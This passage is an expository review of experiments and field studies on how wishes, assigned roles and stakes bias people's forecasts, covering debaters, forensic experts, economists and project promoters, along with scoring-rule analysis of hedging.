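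In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) used the threat of an electric shock to randomly assign which outcome participants would wish for. In their first experiment, 60 participants saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted one way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock a few seconds later. Their answer could not affect the shock, and they earned money for being right, yet they were less accurate when the pattern threatened a shock. The researchers also asked how confident participants were, using a payment method that rewards honest probabilities, and found a similar result.

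Three more experiments replaced shocks with losses of money and found the same bias. In a fifth experiment, which included 600 of the study's 1,714 participants, Engelmann and colleagues described the money as either a loss or a gain. Participants were wishful about losses but slightly pessimistic about gains. Earlier economics experiments had mostly used gains, which may be why their results were so mixed.

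Engelmann and colleagues model wishful thinking as a trade between comfort and accuracy. In the model, a person's belief moves away from the frightening answer by

σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where σ is how much the person suffers from dread, q is the chance of harm if the frightening answer is true, Z is how bad the harm is, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental cost of self-deception, which is higher when the evidence is clear. The experiments support the part about evidence: harder patterns produced more bias. They give less support to the rest. Losses of £5 did not produce significantly more bias than losses of 10 pence. Raising the prize for accuracy, by a factor of up to 200, made no difference in the first three experiments. It helped only in the fourth, where participants could take up to 40 seconds to count coloured dots, and then only for those who used the chance to work harder.

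*Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024) tested this in a setting with higher stakes, the Argentine presidential election of 2023. The study asked 1,162 students and alumni of a public university to forecast inflation, unemployment and the price of a dollar under each possible president. Half could earn extra chances at a $100 prize if these forecasts were accurate. The other half could earn them for accurate forecasts of unrelated things, such as football results. On average, the second group forecast that a dollar would cost 471 pesos more on the parallel currency market under their least favourite candidate than under their favourite. Rewarding accuracy on the economic forecasts cut this gap by 110 pesos. The gaps for inflation and unemployment shrank by amounts too small to distinguish from chance.

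Since Marino Fages assigned the payments at random, the 110 pesos probably reflect bias or political cheering. The remaining 361 are harder to interpret. Some may be bias that the prize was too small to shift, but some may arise because people vote against candidates they sincerely expect to wreck the currency.

### When a wish changes the forecast

Most of these results fit together if wishes affect forecasts mainly when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, as it is for evenly matched cars, close football games, unanswerable trivia questions and patterns shown for a fraction of a second. A jar of beads in plain view is much less ambiguous. Wishes also affect predictions of what will happen more than estimates of probability. The Dow Jones experiment fits less well, because share prices are hard to forecast and the prize still had no visible effect, but the researchers in that experiment had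 asked for probabilities and paid for accuracy.

Two other explanations are weaker. Engelmann and colleagues made losses 50 times larger and found no clear sign that strong wishes have more effect than weak ones, though Massey and colleagues may be right that they do. The difference between losses and gains also does not appear in every study. Students in the card experiments readily predicted cards that would win them a dollar, and the toy-car races offered only points and snacks.

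Hope can easily bias a ridership forecast because the evidence is ambiguous, the forecaster usually chooses which past lines to look at, and years may pass before anyone can check the answer. Asking for a probability and supplying a fixed set of comparable lines should help with a shopkeeper who wants busy trains. It is less clear what to expect from the contractor, who earns the same fee whether the trains are full or empty but wants the city to make a particular decision. Participants in the experiments with cards, races and shocks had no decision to influence.

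## What arguing for an assigned side does to factual beliefs

Negotiators and debaters try to influence a decision, and researchers can assign their sides at random. Loewenstein, Babcock and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, in which pairs of students tried to settle a lawsuit.

### The motorcycle case

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a case in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knows the other has the same file. They have 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agree, the driver pays $30,560, the amount a real judge awarded after reading the file. The students don't know this amount while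 they bargain.

Before bargaining, each student guesses the judge's award and earns a small bonus for coming close, so both students in a pair have a reason to give the same answer. The first version of the experiment, published in 1993, had 160 students. Those on the motorcyclist's side predicted an average award of $38,953, and those on the driver's side $24,426, according to Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*. The gap is nearly half the actual award.

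The students also said what settlement would be fair, and the two sides were even further apart, at $37,028 and $19,318. But fairness is partly a question of values. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), an earlier experiment on wage bargaining, also measured views of fairness, and found that the more biased the negotiators' views were, the longer their strikes lasted. The predicted award is better evidence about factual beliefs, because it had a right answer and the students earned money for getting near it.

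*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) used the same case in a mock trial, in which Babcock and colleagues varied when people learned their sides. According to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues collected, the gap between the two predictions was $25,491 wider in pairs who knew their sides before reading the file than in pairs who learned them only after making their predictions.

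That comparison confirms that the assignment caused the gap, but it can't show whether the students believed their answers, because the second group had no side when they made their predictions. The negotiations are more informative because both groups by then had the same sides and the same money to gain. The pairs who had known their sides while reading were still less likely to settle, which lying alone would not explain. In the lecture *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

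In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side before reading the case were again less likely to settle, but the effects on their judgments were, on average, about half the original size. The effect on the predicted award fell from 0.93 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the effect on the settlement they considered fair fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

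Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication a success, although their Bayesian analysis mostly favoured no effect over the original finding. They attribute this to the new effect being much smaller than the original. The direction of the original result seems more trustworthy than its size. They also found that the effect on settlement came entirely from students giving more weight to the legal arguments on their own side.

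The bias can be expensive. In the 1997 experiment, the two predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs who settled and by $41,800 in pairs who did not. Babcock and colleagues had found in earlier work that telling students about the bias did not help. Students who had heard about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better.

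### Law students before a mock Supreme Court

The students in the motorcycle case played the parties to the lawsuit, who gain or lose from the result, but a lawyer argues for someone else. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested 391 students at two leading American law schools to see whether arguing on another person's behalf has the same effect.

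The students argued an insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*, in groups of three. One represented the government, one represented the defendant, and one played a Supreme Court justice. In most classes, they had 15 to 30 minutes to read about the case and 10 minutes to argue it. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. Of the students who had argued for the government, 50 per cent predicted that it would win, compared with 40 per cent of the justices and 20 per cent of the students who had argued against it.

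This 30-point gap appeared within 40 minutes of the students learning their sides. The gap was 29 points in a class that had known its sides for five days, but that class also had different reading material, and the 29-point estimate is imprecise.

Some of these predictions may have been hopeful hunches, but that can't explain the whole effect. Spamann also asked students how certain they were, from 50 to 100 per cent, and used their answers to work out the probability each student gave the government. The same pattern appeared, though the estimate was less precise.

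Before they answered, half the students in two of the classes saw a reminder that they had been advocates in the argument and that the instructor now wanted their opinion as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those in the in-class groups who did not. Spamann found no sign that the reminder worked, but only 51 of the students who saw it had argued for a side, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

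Spamann points out that an average gap of 30 points could arise even if 70 per cent of the students were unbiased and the assignment changed the predictions of the other 30 per cent.

### Debaters with 15 minutes to prepare

Schwardmann and colleagues studied tournament debaters who, unlike law students still learning to argue, had been debating for more than two years on average. The debaters cared a good deal about winning. They completed 4,854 surveys about 19 motions.

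In one debate, the proposition argued for a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Before the debate, the researchers asked for the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people interviewed in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. This would help the proposition if true, but whether it was true had no effect on who won the debate.

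To measure debaters' confidence in their side's case, the researchers also asked for the probability that the proposition would win at least half of the parallel debates on the same motion. The question excluded the debater's own debate, so good speakers had no reason to give a higher answer just because they expected to win. Finally, debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion.

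The table shows how much further the proposition's answers leaned towards the motion than the opposition's did. The 95 per cent intervals come from the published standard errors.

| What debaters gave | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of factual statements | 7.2 points (5.1 to 9.2) | 5.1 points (2.6 to 7.5) |
| Confidence in the proposition's case | 5.9 points (4.0 to 7.8) | 7.9 points (5.4 to 10.5), online tournaments only |
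| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps (−0.09 to 0.29) | 0.20 steps (0.01 to 0.39) |

Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to produce the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence. Both sides seem to have shifted towards their assigned positions. On a scale where higher numbers favour the proposition, factual beliefs at the online tournaments averaged 60.5 among proposition debaters, 51.5 among opposition debaters and 54.6 among adjudicators, who had no side.

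If the two sides shift by equal amounts, each moves about 3.6 percentage points, enough to change a close decision. A consultant who would have put the probability of high ridership at 0.30 would put it at about 0.336 after preparing the case for the rail line, and the city would build.

The confidence gap shows that debaters were overconfident about their side's case, whatever the results of the debates. If opposition debaters gave the proposition a 50 per cent chance of winning at least half of the other debates, proposition debaters would have given it about 56 per cent. The two groups' probabilities for their own side's success would then add up to about 106 per cent instead of 100, so at least one group must have been too confident.

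The donations provide much weaker evidence. Before the debate, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. It was 0.28 steps at the two in-person tournaments and absent at the two online ones. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated in the survey. Another possible explanation is that preparing a case for 15 minutes changes what people think is true more easily than what they want to support.

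Schwardmann and colleagues compared the 7.2-point effect with that of the debaters' politics. Debaters whose political leanings matched the motion gave answers 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did. The side they had been randomly assigned a quarter of an hour earlier therefore affected their answers more than their political views did. However, most of the debaters were fairly liberal students, and politics would probably divide the general public more.

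The size of the effect also depended on the topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. On a motion about seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, the gap was reversed. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that about 62 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between debates and the rest is chance. Topics with large gaps in factual beliefs did not generally have large gaps in confidence. An analyst therefore can't correct an advocate's estimate by subtracting a standard 7 points.

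### After an hour of hearing the other side

An hour's debate did little to bring the two sides together, even though everyone heard the same arguments. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly and the gap in confidence widened slightly, but both changes were small enough to be chance. The study had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

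Debaters at the online tournaments had been listening to the other side, since the average number of arguments they could think of for it rose from 2.8 to 3.5 during the debate. The political gap in factual beliefs also fell, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the debaters spent that hour defending their assigned side, which for many meant arguing against their own politics.

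The effect also outlasted the debate. At the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the same facts again on the second day, when debaters had moved on to other motions. The gap was still about 80 per cent as large as just after the debates. If a city asks a consultant to argue for the rail line on Monday and to give an impartial forecast on Tuesday, the forecast may still favour the line.

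### Ten times the prize

At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 points with the €50 prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the drop was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise enough that the larger prize could have removed almost all of the confidence gap or none of it.

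The factual result is what one would expect if the debaters believed their answers, but they also had little to lose. Adjudicators had a 69.3 per cent chance of winning the prize on a question, compared with 65.3 per cent for debaters answering for €50. Being less accurate therefore cost a debater about €2 on average for each of the two answers the researchers picked for payment, and nothing for the rest. The tenfold increase raised this loss from only about 19 cents.

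### Why the effect was larger in the laboratory

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with nine effects from seven earlier experiments, including the 1993 and 1995 mock trials. The earlier effects averaged 0.87 standard deviations. The three tournament effects averaged 0.18, about 21 per cent as large.

That figure understates the effect on beliefs, because the average includes the donations, which hardly moved. The effect on factual beliefs was 0.26 standard deviations, about 30 per cent of the laboratory average. The laboratory average is also probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish large effects and researchers may choose cases that leave plenty of room for bias. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the mock trial, the effect on the predicted award was 0.39, much closer to the tournament result.

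The students also had a file of conflicting testimony, which gave them many chances to favour one side, while the debaters had no file and were not allowed to research the topic. Consultants who spend months with the evidence for a rail project are more like the students in this respect, so the smaller tournament figure is not necessarily the better estimate of their bias.

### Advisers and valuers

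Assigned roles also affect how people value things. In the 2010 experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, representing a buyer or a seller was enough to create a gap between the agents' valuations, even without a commission or an audience.

In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, some participants earned a commission for advising others to buy a particular investment. When these advisers later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it than advisers who had earned no commission. Advisers who had only been lying to their clients would have had no reason to buy it themselves. A few may have done so to look consistent, though buying an investment is a costly way to do that. The experiment had only 99 participants.

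### How preparing a case changes a belief

These experiments suggest that much of the shift is sincere. It is harder to tell whether the shift is also motivated, because preparing a case changes what a person has been thinking about as well as what they want.

After 15 minutes, debaters had come up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Using a statistical method called mediation analysis, Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance explained 44 per cent of the gap in confidence but only 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs. This makes sense, because a list of arguments is better evidence of which case is stronger than of the result of an opinion survey. The estimates are rough because the researchers assigned the sides at random but not the number of arguments, and debaters who already found their side convincing may have thought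 of more arguments for it.

Most of the gap in factual beliefs therefore has some other cause. Debaters may want their side to be right. Another explanation, coherence-based reasoning, doesn't require any such desire. People who lean towards one conclusion reinterpret each piece of evidence until it all seems to fit, and being assigned a side provides the initial lean. A student who starts from the idea that the driver was at fault may find the witness who blames the driver more reliable, which makes the driver seem more at fault.

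Spamann prefers this kind of explanation because, as Engel and Glöckner observed, the bias persists after people have given up the role and no longer have a reason to favour it. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) also describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants believed that the judge had already decided the case. The participants' own verdicts still leaned towards their assigned roles. This is good evidence that a role can bias people who have no stake in the result. It doesn't show that a stake adds nothing, and people may still want to have been right.

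Zhang and Rand's comparison of persuaders with summarisers addresses this question more directly. According to its title, people who come to believe their own case need not have deceived themselves in order to persuade others. The cause of the bias affects which remedy might work for the city. If the cause is one-sided preparation, removing the consultant's fee would not solve the problem, because a consultant with no financial interest in the rail line could still become biased by writing the case for it.

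### Experience and winning

Experienced debaters were less biased about facts. The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among debaters with less experience and 4 points among those with more. Debaters who had often reached the later rounds of major tournaments showed a similar advantage. But the gap in confidence was about 6 points regardless of experience. Debaters may learn through practice to separate facts from arguments, or people who can already do this may be more likely to keep debating. Either explanation is consistent with the study's results, because experience was not randomly assigned.

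Debaters know that arguing a side changes what people believe, and their beliefs still shift, so ignorance of the bias is probably not the main problem. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the online adjudicators, many of them experienced debaters, to predict how far apart the two sides' answers would be. The adjudicators predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right.

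Believing their own case may even help debaters persuade. Adjudicators gave debaters slightly higher scores when the beliefs they had stated at the start of the tournament matched the side they were later given. The tournaments assigned sides at random, so these debaters had not chosen the cases they could argue best. The result is only marginally significant, and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, a competition that rewards persuasion will slightly favour people who believe what they are arguing, whether or not it is true.

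## Evidence from working experts and project promoters

Unlike debaters, who hold their side for about an hour, forensic psychologists, economists and engineers give estimates for a living. Their training and the need to protect their reputations might make them more careful, but they also have clients and employers to please.

### Psychologists hired by one side

In some American states, a court can confine a sex offender beyond their sentence if it judges them dangerous enough, and the prosecution and the defence may each hire an expert to assess the risk. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe field studies in which opposing experts scored the same offenders on the same tests and tended to give scores that favoured the side that had hired them, a pattern called the allegiance effect. The field studies could not establish its cause,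 since lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way.

To rule that out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues decided which side each expert would work for in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They trained 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists on two tests and then offered them paid work scoring real case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, half the experts spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent the prosecution, and half with one who claimed to represent the defence. The experts then scored the same files for $100 apiece. The lawyer also hinted at more work to come, according to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Only four of the 108 guessed that the researchers had made up the legal case.

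Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effects of up to d = 0.85. Like g in the studies of wishful thinking, d measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

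The effect was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) than on the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less reliant on subjective judgment. An expert using the PCL-R has to judge, for example, whether an offender lacks remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts such as earlier convictions.

Prosecution experts' scores on the PCL-R, which has a maximum of 40, averaged about three points higher than defence experts' scores on each of the three main files. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs, according to Pacific Standard. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. Six points can matter a good deal in court, where a score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger.

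Because the experts were randomly assigned to a side, the lawyers' choice of expert can't explain the difference in scores. We can't tell which side's scores shifted, because nobody scored the files for a neutral client. We also can't tell whether the experts were lying or had persuaded themselves. Their fee didn't depend on the score, but an expert who hoped for more work had a reason to please the lawyer. In follow-up surveys, the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. Public-sector clinicians suspected those in private practice of it, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. These answers fit sincere bias, though an expert who had shaded the scores on purpose would be unlikely to admit it.

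### Later experiments and surveys

Later research mostly agrees. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, cite two Canadian studies that found similar differences in PCL-R scores. They also describe a study by McAuliff and Arter in which allegiance bias appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (2020) reports a bias in all three of its experiments, in which people acting as expert witnesses judged whether a statement was reliable. But when Arbiyah and colleagues reused the same case materials and letters from lawyers, they did not find a bias.

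In their own experiment, Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse, along with a letter hiring them for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants then rated how likely it was that the allegations were true on a slider from 0 to 100, which is close to a probability estimate. The average rating was about 20 among those hired by the defence, 27 among those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 among those hired by the court.

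These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers had originally planned for at least 206 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants hired by the defence did differ from those hired by the victim's lawyer in the evidence they considered most important, focusing more on reasons to doubt the allegations. But each lawyer's letter gave that side's view of the case, so one-sided reading may explain this difference just as well as a stake would.

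An expert can also favour a client without saying anything false. To turn a Static-99R score into a probability of reoffending, the expert chooses a comparison group and a period, then looks up how often offenders in that group with that score reoffended within that period. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 109 evaluators about which figures they report. Evaluators for the defence were more likely to favour five-year rates for routine samples of offenders, while evaluators for the prosecution were more likely to favour ten-year rates for high-risk samples.

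A group's ten-year rate can't be lower than its five-year rate, so the choice of period alone can raise the probability that a court hears. The survey did not assign evaluators to sides, so it has the identification problem. But it reveals a form of shading that would be hard to catch by checking an expert's figures. A rail consultant could shade an estimate in the same way by reporting the share of lines that became busy within ten years instead of five.

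### Growth forecasts before a vote

Researchers can't randomly assign an economist to work for a government, but they can check whether forecasts change as an election approaches. *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Cipullo and Reslow, 2022) did this for the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It compared governments with other forecasters, the months before an election with the months after it, and election years with other years. These comparisons account for governments that are always optimistic and for election years in which everyone finds growth hard to predict. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more governments overestimated growth during campaigns.

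| Country | When elections took place | Forecasts for the same year | Forecasts for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.27 |
| Sweden | September | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| United Kingdom | Spring | 0.16 | 0.02 (not significant) |

The timing makes sense if governments weigh votes against their reputation for accuracy. By November, most of the year's growth has happened, so people would soon see that an inflated forecast for that year was wrong.

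Other results also suggest that elections cause the bias. American forecasts for the next year were about 0.4 points too high when the president could run again, but showed no clear bias when term limits prevented it. In the United States and Sweden, the bias was about twice as large when the race looked closest as in an average election year. Sweden's Ministry of Finance raised its forecasts before elections, while the National Institute of Economic Research, a government agency that produces independent forecasts, did not.

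In 2010, Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury to a new Office for Budget Responsibility. The forecasts became less optimistic overall, but the extra optimism before elections did not measurably shrink. The data include only two general elections after the reform, so this is weak evidence that the reform failed.

Cipullo and Reslow acknowledge that they can't see what governments forecast in private. Ministers may inflate an honest forecast before publishing it, or their officials may become overconfident during a campaign.

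The Brexit referendum of 2016 is closer to the city's decision about the rail line, because some forecasters stood to lose money if the vote went one way. In *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow (2024) compared forecasts by financial institutions, which had more to lose from leaving the European Union, with those of other forecasters. The institutions' share prices fell by an average of 16 per cent in the two days after the vote. Their forecasts of growth in 2017 if Britain left were 0.73 percentage points lower than those of other forecasters, while the two groups' forecasts for staying did not clearly differ. The average forecast for leaving was 0.48 per cent, but the economy grew by about 1.9 per cent.

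Bizzotto and colleagues use a model to explain why a forecaster might distort only one of the two forecasts. The forecaster wants Remain to win but also wants a reputation for honesty, and people can check only the forecast for the option that wins. Most people expected Remain to win, so a false forecast about Leave would probably never be checked. In their numerical example, the forecaster tells the truth if a Remain victory is worth up to 1.9 times as much to them as a perfect reputation. They lie only about Leave if it is worth between 1.9 and 15.4 times as much, and about both options if it is worth more than that.

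The same reasoning applies to an opponent of the rail line. If the city decides not to build because of a pessimistic forecast, nobody will learn whether the trains would have been busy.

Before the Brexit vote, the surveys recorded each institution's forecast only for a Remain outcome, so Bizzotto and colleagues had to use Leave forecasts from July, when it was too late to influence voters. They argue that a forecaster who had lied would keep the same number for a while to avoid exposure. In a separate survey, the average forecast for leaving was indeed the same just before and just after the vote.

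Banks may also have been sincerely more pessimistic, perhaps because they could see the likely damage to their own industry. But Bizzotto and colleagues found that the financial institutions the press quoted most had forecasts about 0.4 points lower than the rest, and press coverage shouldn't affect an honest belief. This is reasonable evidence of strategic misreporting, though the most quoted banks may also be the largest and have the most to lose.

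### Republican and Democratic economists

Economists with no money at stake in an election may still care which party governs. For *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) looked up the political donations, voter registrations and past jobs of economists in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey, which publishes their names. Lakdawala reports that the team identified the politics of 122 of the more than 300 economists.

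Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) reports that under Republican presidents, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did, a gap equal to 10 to 15 per cent of average growth. The two groups' growth forecasts were almost identical under Democratic presidents. Their forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no partisan gap.

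The gap alone doesn't show which group was wrong. An early draft by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), which covered a shorter period, described it as Democrats being less optimistic under Republican presidents. The 2025 version attributes it to Republican optimism and reports that Republican economists were less accurate under Republican presidents. This suggests that the Republicans were the ones in error, but bad luck may have contributed. All four American recessions in the study period, 1986 to 2023, began under Republican presidents, so optimistic forecasts in those years would have been less accurate even if they were reasonable when made.

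Kay and colleagues argue that the economists sincerely disagree about how much tax cuts increase growth. In their model, forecasters combine economic data with their prior beliefs, and rely more on those beliefs when the data are noisy, as they are for GDP. As evidence, they found that Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news.

Simple party loyalty explains the results less well, because loyal Republicans should have been gloomier than Democrats under a Democratic president, and they weren't. The lack of a gap for inflation and unemployment is less informative, because both are easier to forecast than GDP and wishes have the most effect when the evidence is ambiguous, as in the toy-car races.

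The tax explanation also has problems. Economists who think tax cuts raise growth should presumably expect tax rises to reduce it, yet Republicans were no gloomier under Bill Clinton, who raised taxes in 1993. Some economists may also have come to believe in tax cuts because their party favours them, so a sincere belief could still have a motivational cause. Honest disagreement seems the better explanation, but the study can't rule out that motivational bias contributed to the disagreement.

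Ordinary households show a related pattern. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) reports that Americans' expectations for the national economy reverse sharply along party lines when the presidency changes parties, while their expectations for their own finances and jobs do not. Personal experience may limit the influence of partisan beliefs. People may also use questions about the national economy to show support for their party.

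### Industry experts who expect higher costs

*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* combines three surveys from the United States and Europe about costs in 2030. Industry experts gave estimates 32 per cent higher than those of comparable academics, although one might expect people in the industry to promise cheap reactors. Public-sector experts' estimates were 14 per cent higher than academics'.

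People who build reactors may know more about what goes wrong. They may also benefit from a high cost estimate if it helps justify public research money or protects them from blame when a project goes over budget. An analyst who assumes that industry experts are too optimistic and raises their cost estimates to compensate could make the forecast worse.

The effect of an expert's employer also depends on the technology, and it extends to confidence as well as optimism. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) pooled 19 surveys of 215 experts on five energy technologies. Academics were less confident in their estimates than experts in government or industry.

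Experts on a technology can also be too pessimistic about it. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the cost of wind power fell much faster in the five years after a 2015 survey than its experts had predicted. That error is little evidence about motives without a comparison to other experts who had less at stake.

### Promoters of large projects

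Promoters of large projects have a stake in the decision, but the effect of that stake is hard to isolate from their forecasting records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that forecasts greatly overestimated demand for railways but not for roads, and some of the railway error may come from counting only the lines that cities built.

Suppose ten cities each consider a rail line that would carry 10,000 passengers a day. By chance, five of the ten honest forecasters predict 8,000 and five predict 12,000. If cities build only when the forecast is above 11,000, they will build five lines, and each will carry 2,000 fewer passengers a day than predicted. The ten forecasts were correct on average, but only the five that were too high can be checked against actual ridership.

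Comparing railways with roads doesn't fully separate exaggeration by promoters from the effect of how projects are selected. Competition for grants gives rail promoters a reason to exaggerate, but it also means that funders choose the projects with the highest forecasts. Either would make rail forecasts look worse than road forecasts. Similarly, when a contract goes to the lowest bidder, the winner is likely to have underestimated the cost, even if every bidder was honest.

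Selection can explain only errors up to a certain size. In the example, no honest forecast was off by more than 2,000 passengers, so selection can't produce a larger shortfall than that. If the lines had carried only 5,000 passengers each, the city would need another explanation, such as exaggeration, sincere optimism or a recession. Whatever the explanation, the city can use the record of past projects to correct a promoter's forecast.

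### What a shaded forecast does to a probability

Most of these experts didn't state a probability. The forensic experts in the 2013 experiment gave test scores, and the economists gave a single figure for growth. The credibility ratings, the survey on reoffending rates and the energy surveys involved probabilities more directly. The energy surveys asked, for example, for a cost that the actual figure had only a one-in-ten chance of falling below. Of these three, only the credibility experiment assigned the client at random, and its difference of about 7 points between the two sides could be due to chance.

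A small change in a point forecast can change a probability substantially if the forecast is close to the threshold that matters. Suppose an economist expects growth of 1 per cent next year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the economy will shrink is 16 per cent. Lowering the forecast by 0.73 points, the size of the Brexit gap, raises that chance to 39 per cent. But if the economist had expected growth of 3 per cent, the same change would raise the chance of a shrinking economy only from about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

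The economist could also leave the forecast at 1 per cent but claim to be less sure of it. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 points would raise the chance of a shrinking economy from 16 to 31 per cent, but a researcher who compared only the growth forecasts would find no bias.

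## Paying for accuracy when the expert has a stake

An expert with a stake weighs the payment for accuracy against that stake, so an honest report may not be their best choice even under a proper scoring rule. The distortion depends on whether the stake is in the event or in the decision. The city can make accuracy matter more or less by multiplying the quadratic rule by k, so that it pays k[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the report and x is 1 if ridership is high and 0 if it is low.

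### A stake in the event

Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, considered experts whose wealth depends on the event they are forecasting, like the shopkeeper on the rail route. Suppose construction has already begun, so the forecast can't affect whether the line goes ahead. The city only wants to know how many trains to order. Apart from any payment for the forecast, the shopkeeper will have wealth of 200 if ridership is high and 100 if it is low.

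Most people are risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. Economists call the value of that extra dollar its marginal utility. Write m₁ for the shopkeeper's marginal utility if ridership is high and m₀ if it is low. As the report r rises, the payment grows at a rate of 2k(1 − r) if the trains are busy and shrinks at a rate of 2kr if they are empty. With a credence of p, the shopkeeper does best where these two effects balance:

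p × 2k(1 − r) × m₁ = (1 − p) × 2kr × m₀.

Rearranging gives Kadane and Winkler's result for the quadratic rule:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀.

The reported odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of marginal utility with the event to marginal utility without it. If the shopkeeper's utility is the logarithm of wealth, marginal utility is 1 divided by wealth. For a small payment, the ratio is therefore (1/200)/(1/100), or 1/2, and the shopkeeper halves the odds. The shopkeeper reports a credence of 0.40 as 0.25 and a credence of 0.80 as 0.67.

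The shopkeeper is hedging, or using the forecast as insurance. A low report pays more when the trains are empty, which is when the shop needs the money. Hedging shifts the report in the opposite direction from wishful thinking, so the two can cancel out. If the evidence supports 0.40 but hope has raised the shopkeeper's credence to 0.57, halving the odds brings the report back to 0.40. Someone who would lose from the event reports too high a probability. For example, if a homeowner puts the chance of a flood at 0.10 and a flood would cut their wealth from 200 to 100, they report 0.18.

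De Finetti hoped that analysts could avoid such problems by keeping payments small. That works for an expert with no stake, because their wealth is almost the same whatever happens, but Kadane and Winkler showed that it fails for an expert with a stake. However little the city pays, the shopkeeper is still twice as rich when the trains are busy. Large payments are not much better. Raising the maximum payment to 100, as much as the shopkeeper stands to gain from busy trains, would raise the report only from 0.25 to 0.33.

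### Dice, bonuses and side bets

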